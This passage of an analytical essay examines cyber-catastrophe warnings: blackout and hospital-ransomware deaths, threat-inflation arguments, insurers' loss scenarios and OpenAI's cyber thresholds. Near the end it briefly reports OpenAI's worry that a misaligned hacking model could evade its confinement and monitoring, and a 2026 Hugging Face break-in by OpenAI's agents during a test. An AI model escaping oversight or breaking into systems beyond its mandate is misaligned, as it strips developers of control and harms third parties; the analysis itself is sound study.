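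Planners who expect panic can make matters worse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor took police off search and rescue to deal with looters, and many of the most lurid reports of violence later proved false. Lawson thought cyber-doom scenarios encouraged the same mistake, leading governments towards military control and an "Internet kill switch". He favoured maintenance, repair and decentralised systems.

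Past blackouts largely support his view. During the 2003 blackout in New York, volunteers directed traffic, thousands of people walked home across the bridges, and police made fewer arrests than on an ordinary night. In April 2025 an electrical failure blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. People queued for buses and bought candles and battery radios, and most had power again by the next morning.

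New York's blackout of July 1977 is the standard counterexample. Looters and arsonists damaged about 1,600 shops in a single night, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. The city was nearly bankrupt, unemployment was high and the blackout came during a heatwave. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were much calmer, so poverty and distrust seem to have mattered more than darkness. But a government cannot assume that an attack will come when social conditions are good.

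Most of this evidence also comes from outages that lasted less than a few days and that nobody caused on purpose. Neighbours who share food for three days may be less generous by the third week. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last homes got power back about eleven months later. Communities cleared roads, ran shared kitchens and carried water to old people, and public order held. But many people left the island, and many others died.

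### Deaths in long blackouts

Even when people stay calm, a blackout can kill those who depend on powered equipment such as ventilators. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell modelled New York's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends, and compared the deaths expected on the days of the 2003 blackout with the number that occurred. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. In total, about 90 more people died than expected, even though most people in the city had power again within about a day.

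The estimate for accidents is imprecise, ranging from 28% to 287%, because the blackout was short and accidents are rare. The estimated rise in deaths from disease is more precise and accounts for most of the total. Counting only obvious causes such as falls and fires would have missed most of these deaths.

The same gap appeared in Texas. State officials attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 storm and its power cuts, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning after burning fuel indoors to keep warm. BuzzFeed News, using a statistical model of expected deaths, estimated about 700 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Both figures include people the cold would have killed even with the power on, so neither counts only deaths caused by the blackout.

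Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in Puerto Rico in the six months after Hurricane Maria. The storm also blocked roads, damaged hospitals and cut off water, so the power outage caused only part of that toll. Still, when basic services fail for months, thousands of people can die without any panic or collapse of public order. Lawson's argument is therefore strong against the claim that society would disintegrate, but it gives much less reason to expect few deaths. To cause deaths on that scale, an attacker would have to keep services down far longer than any hacker has managed.

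### Deaths linked to hospital ransomware

Deaths from hacking are hard to count because death certificates don't record ransomware as a cause. The strongest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a paper by the American health economists Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). It matched a database of 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65.

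The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because these patients could not choose to go elsewhere. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between these groups at hospitals in the state that had not been attacked, and treated any additional gap at the attacked hospitals as the effect of the attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the attack the gap would have been about the same at both sets of hospitals.

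The published estimate is that an attack raised the chance of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points from a baseline of about 3.7%, or roughly 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients caught in an attack. The estimate was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later. The standard errors in the appendix by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay imply that the true effect could be from about 0.4 to 2.3 points.

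The result is less settled than the headline increase of 34–38% suggests. In an earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used a broader comparison group and found a rise of 0.77 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have brought forward some deaths that would soon have happened anyway, or the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show a small effect. In the published appendix, leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the estimate only slightly but makes it less certain.

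The mechanism is plausible because attacked hospitals lost access to records and scans. Their Medicare revenue from imaging fell by 44% in the first week, and they treated 26% fewer patients arriving by ambulance. Neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no rise in deaths there. But the attacks on the 163 hospitals were spread over six years. If hackers disabled every hospital in a region on the same day, no neighbouring hospital could take the patients, and the average effect of past attacks would be a poor guide to the harm.

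The team's earlier estimates implied that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those six years, according to SecureWorld (2024). The full toll is probably higher, since the data excluded younger patients and everyone outside traditional Medicare. The British evidence is less alarming. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% at English hospitals infected by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. They found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they considered this a crude measure.

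On 3 June 2024 a Russian-speaking gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. The attack delayed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) describes it as the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death.

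These findings qualify the claim that hacking has never killed anyone. Hacking has probably killed dozens of people, and perhaps hundreds, by delaying care. The findings do not suggest that a mass-casualty attack is much closer, because the deaths came from many separate crimes.

### Recorded losses and the severe harm threshold

The table compares the largest failures described here with the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, 2,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. It leaves out injuries, which nobody has counted consistently.

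| Event | Attack? | Estimated cost | Share of $200 billion | Deaths | Share of 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | No | $4–10 billion | 2–5% | About 90 in New York | About 5% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Over $10 billion | About 5% | None confirmed | 0 |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | No | About $90 billion | 45% | 2,975 in Puerto Rico | About 150% |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | No | $80–130 billion | 40–65% | 246 to about 700 | 12–35% |
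| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | No | $5.4 billion at large US firms | About 3% | None confirmed | 0 |
| Microsoft outage, 2026 | No | $0.1–0.7 billion insured | Under 1% | None reported | 0 |
| US hospital ransomware, 2016–2021 | Yes, 74 attacks | No total | Unknown | 42–67 Medicare patients | 2–3% |

On these figures, only the hurricane meets either test. An attack would have to cost about twenty times as much as NotPetya to meet the financial test. To meet the test for deaths, all recorded hospital ransomware attacks over six years, combined, would need to have killed at least thirty times as many Medicare patients as they did.

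Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance researcher, has made the broadest count of cyber catastrophes. He identified 21 since 1998, with a total cost of roughly $300 billion after inflation. A single event at the $200 billion threshold would do about two-thirds as much damage as all 21 combined. The costliest on his list is MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, at more than $60 billion in today's money. That would put the recorded maximum at about a third of the threshold instead of a twentieth. The MyDoom estimate is much weaker than the one for NotPetya because it relies on assumptions about working time lost across millions of PCs, while several of NotPetya's victims published their losses in company accounts.

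Johansmeyer argues that cyber losses stay smaller than storm losses partly because they are reversible. A company can restore its data from a backup, but a flooded house has to be rebuilt. This fits most past attacks, though it depends on victims having good backups and on hackers not damaging machinery.

Insurers' scenarios are far larger. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the worst version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. These studies were designed to test whether insurers could survive an extreme event, so they use deliberately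 improbable scenarios. The figures estimate the cost of a successful attack and are not evidence that anyone could carry one out.

Lloyd's has also modelled events closer to those that have happened. *Cloud Down* (2018) estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion, with insurers paying less than $3 billion. Estimates of insured losses from Microsoft's shorter outage in 2026 ranged from under $100 million to $700 million, and CyberCube had put those from the CrowdStrike outage at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Insured losses understate the damage, because many policies pay only after a wait of eight to twelve hours and some cover only malicious attacks. But the gap between these sums and the trillion-dollar scenarios is too wide for these terms to explain.

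The cost of a blackout also depends heavily on when it happens. GovAI's estimate that cutting off 100 million people for a week would cost $100 billion works out at about $143 per person per day. At that rate, the 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people for about a day, would have cost $7 billion, in the middle of the official range. In Texas, about 18 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours, so the same rate gives less than $5 billion, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the winter storm cost $80–130 billion. Much of the difference came from the cold itself, which burst pipes, ruined crops and stopped factories, but homes without heating were also far more likely to flood.

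On 15 February 2021 the Texas grid was four minutes and 37 seconds from a total collapse, which its operator said could have lasted weeks or months. An attacker already inside the grid's control systems who delayed the emergency power cuts by those few minutes might have done more harm than one who spent years preparing to black out dozens of utilities in mild weather. Such an attacker would have needed access in the right place at the right time, and operators could still have ordered the cuts by telephone. Even so, the attack could be much smaller than in the usual scenario, because the weather would cause most of the damage.

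## Threat inflation: what it takes to show a warning is exaggerated

No computer attack has come close to paralysing a country, but this is weaker evidence that the warnings were exaggerated than critics often assume. If the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor had been 2% in every year since 1991, the chance of 35 years without one would have been 49% (0.98³⁵). At 10% a year, it would have been 2.5%. The record is strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent, but it is compatible with a small yearly risk that is still worth guarding against.

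Accusing someone of threat inflation is different from saying that their prediction failed. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) takes its definition from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall. In that definition, elites, who can be officials, contractors, journalists or academics, inflate a threat when they try to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The charge depends on the evidence available at the time of the warning, so a critic needs an estimate by somebody with nothing to gain, which few critics have supplied.

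### Warnings that are false, early or self-defeating

A warning is not necessarily exaggerated if the event it describes never happens. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a flood isn't wrong just because no flood occurs.

Some warnings are right but early. Ronald Gove warned in 1995 that hackers would need little skill. The 2026 attack on French freezers seems to have required little skill, so he may have been roughly right three decades ahead of time, though the damage was modest. But anyone whose prediction has failed can claim to be early, and nobody can refute the claim if the warning had no date.

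It is hardest to show that a warning was exaggerated when the warning may have prevented what it predicted. Many twentieth-century programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Specialists warned that banks, power stations and airlines might fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and correcting this "year 2000 bug", and very little went wrong. That could mean that the work succeeded or that most of it was unnecessary.

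Comparing places that prepared for the Y2K bug with places that did not helps to show whether the warnings were exaggerated or the preparations worked. Sceptics note that Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less, yet had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries ran a lot of software that American suppliers had already fixed, and that the bug did real harm where it survived. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome test results. The bug was real, but predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated, even for a world that had prepared less.

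The same defence is hard to make for cyber Pearl Harbor warnings, because many owners of infrastructure ignored them. Hackers found default passwords at American water utilities in 2023 and on Polish wind farms in 2025. Large electricity companies improved their security, which may have prevented some harm. But if the warnings had kept the whole country safe, default passwords should have been among the first weaknesses fixed.

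### Brito and Watkins's argument

Brito and Watkins, researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote when Congress was considering several large cybersecurity bills. Their argument has three premises.

- Officials and experts described a nearly existential threat but gave the public no evidence that it could check.
- The United States had seen the same pattern before it invaded Iraq in 2003, when the claims turned out to be baseless.
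- A growing industry profited from the fear and could help to create demand for its own services.

They concluded that the country "may be" going through another bout of threat inflation, and that those who wanted regulation should first produce evidence.

Brito and Watkins established the first premise. An influential 2008 report by a CSIS commission had warned that the Defense Department's computers were probed hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared a probe, which almost any amateur can run automatically, to trying a doorknob. They were harder on *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake, which described an attack that kills several thousand Americans and could take fifteen minutes. Most of the evidence in the book that readers could check concerned floods of traffic against websites, which Clarke and Knake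 themselves called primitive. Clarke and Knake also partly blamed a computer worm for the 2003 North American blackout, although the official investigation had ruled that out, and blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three investigations attributed to soot and dust on insulators.

The comparison with Iraq is about how a claim gains authority. In September 2002 the *New York Times*, citing anonymous officials, reported that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice-President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper on television to support the administration's case. Brito and Watkins found a similar pattern in 2009 and 2010. The *Wall Street Journal* quoted anonymous intelligence officials who said that foreign hackers had penetrated the power grid, and a *New York Times* reviewer used that article to vouch for Clarke and Knake's book.

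They also thought that officials in both debates had lumped separate dangers together. In 2002 the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered both nuclear weapons, which Iraq was unlikely to have, and chemical weapons, which it was more likely to have but which were far less destructive. "Cyberattack" can similarly cover both flooding a website with traffic and derailing a train.

American officials kept much of their evidence secret, as they had over Iraq, when they warned from late 2021 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and this time the warning was right. Outsiders cannot judge a warning based on secret evidence, which is a reason to withhold belief but not to conclude that the warning is false. Brito and Watkins showed that the cyber warnings were unsupported, but not that they were inflated, because their own definition of inflation requires a disinterested estimate of the threat,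 and hardly any existed in 2011.

They did describe the evidence they would accept. They called Stuxnet a verifiable threat because investigators had taken its code apart, anyone could examine it, and its effect on Iran's centrifuges was largely confirmed. They added that one case proves such weapons are possible but doesn't show how likely anyone is to use them on a power grid.

### Speakers with something to sell

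Jeremy Epstein answered critics of cyber threat warnings in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's CITP. He agreed that governments kept too much secret, because he had seen software executives dismiss threats when nobody could show them hard data. He also reluctantly agreed that defence contractors had moved into cybersecurity in large numbers for the money. But researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived, and he argued that neither secrecy nor profit shows that a problem is imaginary.

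A warning from someone who stands to profit from it is almost no evidence either way about whether a threat is serious. Suppose, for illustration, that a security company would issue a warning 95% of the time if a threat were serious and 90% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the threat 20% likely to be serious should raise that estimate only to about 21% after hearing the company's warning. If an independent engineer would warn 80% of the time when the threat is serious and 10% when it is not, the same person should instead move to about 67% after hearing the engineer's warning. Treating the profit motive as a sign that the danger is false is the same kind of mistake as taking the warning on trust.

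By the same reasoning, a claim deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". Notch's company would probably sell more if customers believed Amodei.

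Epstein's other arguments are less convincing. He likened attempts to get into a network to rattled doorknobs, and thought that thousands a day were a sign of a bad neighbourhood. But automated scanners try every address on the internet, so every connected network gets such attempts. He also compared demanding figures to refusing to fund the CIA until somebody publishes a count of foreign spies, and preferred to rely on experts. In the Iraq case, though, the Energy Department's experts correctly judged the aluminium tubes unsuitable for enrichment, and more senior officials dismissed their judgement.

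He also argued that whatever can happen by accident can happen on purpose. That is true, and the accidental ground stop of November 2026 is a good example. But to cause one deliberately, an attacker would have to find the right router and time the failure.

### Does fear change policy?

Iraq is the strongest evidence that elite claims can change public belief. More than 40% of Americans in one 2006 poll still thought Saddam Hussein was personally involved in the 9/11 attacks, even though President Bush had already admitted that he had no evidence of this.

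The evidence on hacking is more indirect. *The Birth of a Domain*, Reid's 2019 doctoral dissertation, cites polls in which Americans feared cyberattacks more than violent crime, terrorism or nuclear weapons. It also reports that the government's budget for cyber operations had grown to rival its budget for nuclear forces, and argues that fear and optimism were reshaping policy. But a budget can also grow because spying and theft are growing, so the polls and the budget together do not show that fear drove the spending. In the best-known case, fear was not enough to pass a law. A month after Panetta's speech, the Senate blocked the bill he supported.

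Reid also ran a survey experiment on about 1,000 Americans and repeated it with 64 people who knew more about the subject. Some of the 64 worked in the military's cyber units, and others were officers or scholars who worked with the military and had learned about it from briefings. He wanted to know whether people can tell attack from defence in computer operations, because he believed the fear came from difficulty telling them apart. He did not measure whether frightened people choose different policies.

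He randomly assigned the experts to read different descriptions of the same American intrusion into a foreign network. When the purpose was general intelligence, about 35% called it defensive. When the purpose was to collect information that would strengthen American networks, 69% did. Another group read about a foreign government that broke into American networks to strengthen its own defences, and 83% called that offensive. The wider public was more even-handed and tended to call the foreign intrusion defensive too.

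Only 18 experts answered the question about the foreign intrusion, and Reid ran no significance tests. If a larger sample confirmed the pattern, it would mean that specialists read hostile intent into behaviour they excuse at home, which would matter for cases such as Volt Typhoon. They could then overstate a threat sincerely and with nothing to gain from it. Cramer and Thrall's definition does not capture this well, because it emphasises elites who try to create concern.

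The experts were also more likely than the public to choose an offensive strategy as the best one for the United States over the next decade (62.5% against 38.5%). With 64 experts responding, the margin of error on their figure would be about 12 points even if Reid had picked them at random.

### The cost of watching for one great attack

Critics say the warnings do harm even when they don't lead to legislation, because a country watching for one great attack is slow to notice smaller ones. Lawson and Middleton made this argument about the election interference of 2016. Lawson and Valeriano (2020) extended it in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, written the week the SolarWinds operation became public. Russia's foreign intelligence service had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into several government departments. Lawson and Valeriano argued that Washington had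 missed this because it was preoccupied with a possible major hack during the 2020 election.

The timing fits, but a theory that blames whatever officials were watching can account for any surprise. In 2016 the Americans supposedly failed to protect an election because they were too worried about infrastructure, and in 2020 they supposedly failed to catch spies because they were too worried about an election. Lawson and Valeriano mention that Jim Geraghty of *National Review* blamed the 2020 failure on a different distraction. He thought that the government had concentrated on Russian disinformation and had not taken China's 2015 theft of federal personnel files seriously enough. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing where agencies assigned their analysts.

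Lawson and Valeriano are more persuasive about language. Senator Richard Durbin called the SolarWinds hack virtually a declaration of war, although it was espionage. In the same month Sidney Powell, who had been on President Trump's legal team, used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" for an attack on voting machines that never happened. Officials need to respond differently to espionage, an act of war and a false claim, and the phrase makes them harder to tell apart.

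Chatham House gives no data for its wider claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from threats such as ransomware. Extortion has grown. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* analysis, reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. But these figures do not show that the warnings allowed that growth. Attention to infrastructure has sometimes helped the response to ransomware. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021, the US Justice Department gave ransomware investigations a priority similar to terrorism. The remedies also overlap, because changing a default password keeps out thieves, spies and saboteurs.

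Chatham House gives a better example of how press coverage can exaggerate a warning. In November 2024 British newspapers previewed a speech by the minister Pat McFadden under headlines that Putin was ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. McFadden did say that Russia could turn off the lights for millions, but he was mostly discussing the war in Ukraine. Chatham House adds that such headlines help Russia, which wants Western countries to feel vulnerable.

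Stanford FSI's opinion article *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* describes a different harm. While officials watch for a planned attack, an espionage operation could go wrong and start a war that nobody wanted, as the assassination in Sarajevo did in 1914. Reid's experts judged a foreign intrusion with a defensive purpose to be offensive, which is a small piece of evidence for that danger. The article proposes a 72-hour pause before any alliance invokes its mutual defence clause over a cyber incident. It then calls a serious cyber crisis "virtually certain" without giving a date, a habit that critics of the Pearl Harbor scenario complain about.

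### Lawson on the AI companies

In October 2026 Lawson made the same charge against AI developers. He traced their "day after" exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND borrowed the title for its own exercises. In one, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson wrote that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. This was two days after the attack on French refrigerators, and before France blamed Iran for it. Even so, the scenario was right about the attacker but badly wrong about the scale.

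Lawson regards these exercises as useful fiction aimed at members of Congress, comparable to the research that companies publish as marketing. The report he was answering, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), largely supports him. Curi wrote that executives know regulation cannot pass now but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

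His charge that the companies treat catastrophe as inevitable is only partly fair. Curi found that many leading researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Many insiders expected the event within six to twelve months, that is, by October 2027. That forecast is more definite than most warnings of the 1990s, although "major event" could mean almost anything.

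Of the critics' charges, secrecy, the core of Brito and Watkins's case, applies least well to AI warnings. AI companies publish scores on hacking tests, and people outside the companies can try many of the models. Adevărul reports that in August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws, some unnoticed for more than ten years, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Anyone who doubts such a result can examine the flaw, whereas Panetta's audience could not check the evidence for his warning.

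This openness is limited, because a company chooses which scores to publish and outsiders usually cannot rerun a test on a model that it has not released. The tests also mostly measure skill at getting into computers, which is one of the five premises of the cyber Pearl Harbor scenario. A high score proves no more than Panetta did about the other four, which are physical damage, scale, motive and paralysis. So Lawson's comparison fails for the companies' claims about what their models can do, but it largely holds for their claims about the effects on the country.

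### A test for warnings

People can judge a warning, rather than simply believe or disbelieve it, if it describes a specific mechanism from the break-in to the harm, states a probability, gives a date, and rests on evidence that outsiders can examine. Precise wording takes care. The RAND Forecasting Initiative question about AI attacks on infrastructure, which forecasters put at 4%, excluded blocked attacks, data breaches without disruption and, with some exceptions, outages shorter than two hours, so nobody could dispute the result when the deadline passed.

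| | Panetta, October 2012 | Bridgewater, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Names targets such as trains and water supplies, but not how hackers would wreck them | Explains why break-ins should multiply, but leaves the likely impacts to a later paper |
| Probability | None | One in three |
| Date | None | Within a year |
| Evidence open to outsiders | Shamoon and the attacks on banks, but not the intrusions into control systems | A public catalogue of exploited flaws, and the fund's own count of incidents |

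Panetta's warning gave no probability or date, so no number of years without such an attack can strictly refute it. Volt Typhoon has since made his claim about access much more credible. GovAI's study is the closest thing to a disinterested assessment of the rest, and it found that a $100 billion attack on the American grid would be far beyond anything on record. By that standard he overstated the urgency of his worst case, though the study appeared long after his speech and describes obstacles to the attack without estimating its probability.

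Attar and Habib (2026) of Bridgewater make a better case in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*. They argue that defenders must fix every dangerous flaw while an attacker needs only one. They report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen from a month to 11 days, and that the number of zero-days attackers exploit has roughly doubled since the first open-source AI models with strong hacking skills appeared. Outsiders can check the second claim against the American government's public catalogue.

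The fund's count of incidents is harder to check. Attar and Habib assembled it from company filings, disclosures and news reports, then adjusted it for late reporting. The adjustment matters most in the latest months, where they see the surge. MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) says the fund links the start of the surge to the release of a Chinese model, GLM 5.3. Orange Cyberdefense's figures show no break by then. The company counted about 7,500 extortion cases in the first nine months of 2026, a pace about 40% above 2025, compared with average growth of 36% a year over the previous five years. Orange counts only extortion and its figures stop in September, so its data would not show a jump in October.

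The paper's largest gap is in showing how more break-ins would lead to a damaged economy. Bridgewater's forecast sets no threshold for an "economically destabilizing" attack, so it is difficult to compare with other estimates. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI-driven harm that reaches a set number of people or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this was 62% likely by 2050 and, if it happened, gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying those answers gives about 15% by 2031, or around 3% a year, and this includes accidents and errors as well as attacks. Bridgewater's estimate is about ten times higher if it means an attack of that size, but both forecasts could be right if it means a few days of failed payments.

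One year without an attack would not settle whether Bridgewater's estimate is exaggerated. Someone evenly undecided between Bridgewater's one in three and a yearly chance of 5% should, after that year, still give Bridgewater's figure a 41% chance of being right. If the estimate stayed the same, it would take five years without an attack to bring that down to about one in seven.

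## AI cyber thresholds: which catastrophe the documents assume

Bridgewater gave a probability for a destabilising attack but did not define the damage. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly defined a level of hacking ability or an amount of harm without giving a probability, so anyone judging their thresholds has to work out what kind of attack they had in mind. OpenAI has published its reasons in some detail, and its two cyber thresholds are based on quite different ideas of how hacking could cause a disaster.

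### How cyberattack joined the lists in 2023

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities. One was "cyber-offense", the ability to find flaws, write exploits, make good decisions inside a network and avoid detection. They called a risk extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or badly disrupt the political order. They did not work out how a hacking model would do that much damage.

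Two months later seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test whether their models could help people make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether they could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" in cyber. They noted that the same cyber skills help defenders. The cyber commitment named only skills, whereas the weapons commitment named the weapons that could kill people.

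President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, also set no level of damage. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counted a model as dangerous if, among other things, it could enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without describing it.

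Governments and companies grouped cyberattacks with biological weapons before any of them had published an account of a cyber catastrophe. One likely reason is that hacking was easy to test, because security specialists already used capture-the-flag exercises to train and rank people.

OpenAI's own thresholds came out of this process. In a progress report for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) described its work on the July commitments and said it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It published the first version that December.

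### OpenAI's first scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded cyber risk from Low to Critical. A Medium model would, for example, at least double hackers' speed on important tasks. A High model could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets on its own, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A Critical model could develop working zero-days "across all software projects", or invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative.

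Its reasons for the lower levels were about labour. Skilled hackers are scarce and learn from experience, so a model that replaced them or sped up their work would increase the quality or number of attacks. Exploits that take over an iPhone without any action by its owner are rare, and a model that produced them would help attackers of many skill levels.

OpenAI gave a different reason for the Critical threshold. It wrote that exploits for all software "would lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", who could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. It did not define unilateral actors or say what would happen after the hack. OpenAI wrote of millions of deaths from a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, but it gave no figure for cyber.

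The beta included an invented example in which staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a new model will reach the Critical cyber level within six months. Managers then stop its training until they have protective measures in place. The example sets out who must approve what, but does not describe an attacker or a target.

### High and Critical since 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025 and kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open a new route "with no ready precedent".

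In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many operations attackers can run. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI feared that such a model would multiply "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and upset the balance between offence and defence. That means more theft, extortion and espionage, but not physical disasters such as derailed trains.

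This harm is plausible but hard to connect to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even NotPetya fell far short of that definition, so a High model could cause severe harm only if the losses from many attacks added up. IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million. At that average, reaching $200 billion would take roughly 45,000 additional breaches, more than six times the number of extortion cases Orange Cyberdefense counted worldwide in 2025.

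OpenAI's definition does not require a single incident, so a total like this could count. But OpenAI also says it tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or irreversible, and thousands of ordinary breaches spread over a year do not obviously meet that condition.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal. OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold is still catastrophe from unilateral actors hacking military or industrial systems, but it now writes that exploits "could" lead to this, whereas in the beta it wrote "would".

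OpenAI changed the threshold more than its reason for it. A model must now be able to produce exploits for many critical systems to meet the threshold, but OpenAI's explanation still describes a catastrophe caused by exploits for "all software". An attacker who could break into everything would be far more dangerous than one who could break into many systems, and OpenAI does not explain why the lesser ability would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

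Only the Critical level resembles Panetta's scenario. Like his scenario, it involves a sudden attack on military and industrial systems with disastrous results, and it leaves out the steps between getting into a system and causing the disaster. But Panetta's attackers were governments or organised extremists, and in his worst case they struck several targets at once alongside a physical attack. OpenAI's attacker might be one person, and OpenAI does not claim that the country would stop functioning.

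Gartzke's argument about motive, that a government would gain little from a cyber Pearl Harbor, covers only a few dozen governments. If anyone could carry out the attack, one person who wanted to would be enough. Suppose one user in a million would try to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one person would try is about 63% among a million users and about 0.1% among a thousand. This gives OpenAI a good reason to restrict its strongest models to a small group, whatever the motives of states. These percentages cover only attempts, and an attacker who broke into a chemical plant would still need to understand the plant to cause a catastrophe.

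OpenAI also worried that a model that could hack well and act for long periods without direction might get around the systems that confine and monitor it, leaving the company unable to manage its other risks. Cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, once the model reaches High. Panetta's scenario includes no such danger. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, fits this concern better than it fits catastrophe or crime.

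The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. OpenAI's later explanations support the complaint about vagueness. TechInformed reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help substantially with stealthy intrusions into "enterprise or industrial networks". That April, OpenAI had listed both zero-days and industrial targets under Critical, so the difference between the levels now depends largely on how many systems a model can break into and how little help it needs.

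When OpenAI argues for government action, it mostly describes the harm behind its High threshold. Its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, cites infrastructure disruption, ransomware and attacks through software suppliers. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warned that AI can help attackers steal credentials, exploit flaws and work faster.

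### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it said that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework but published no new text. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, and that outside organisations would help to revise it.

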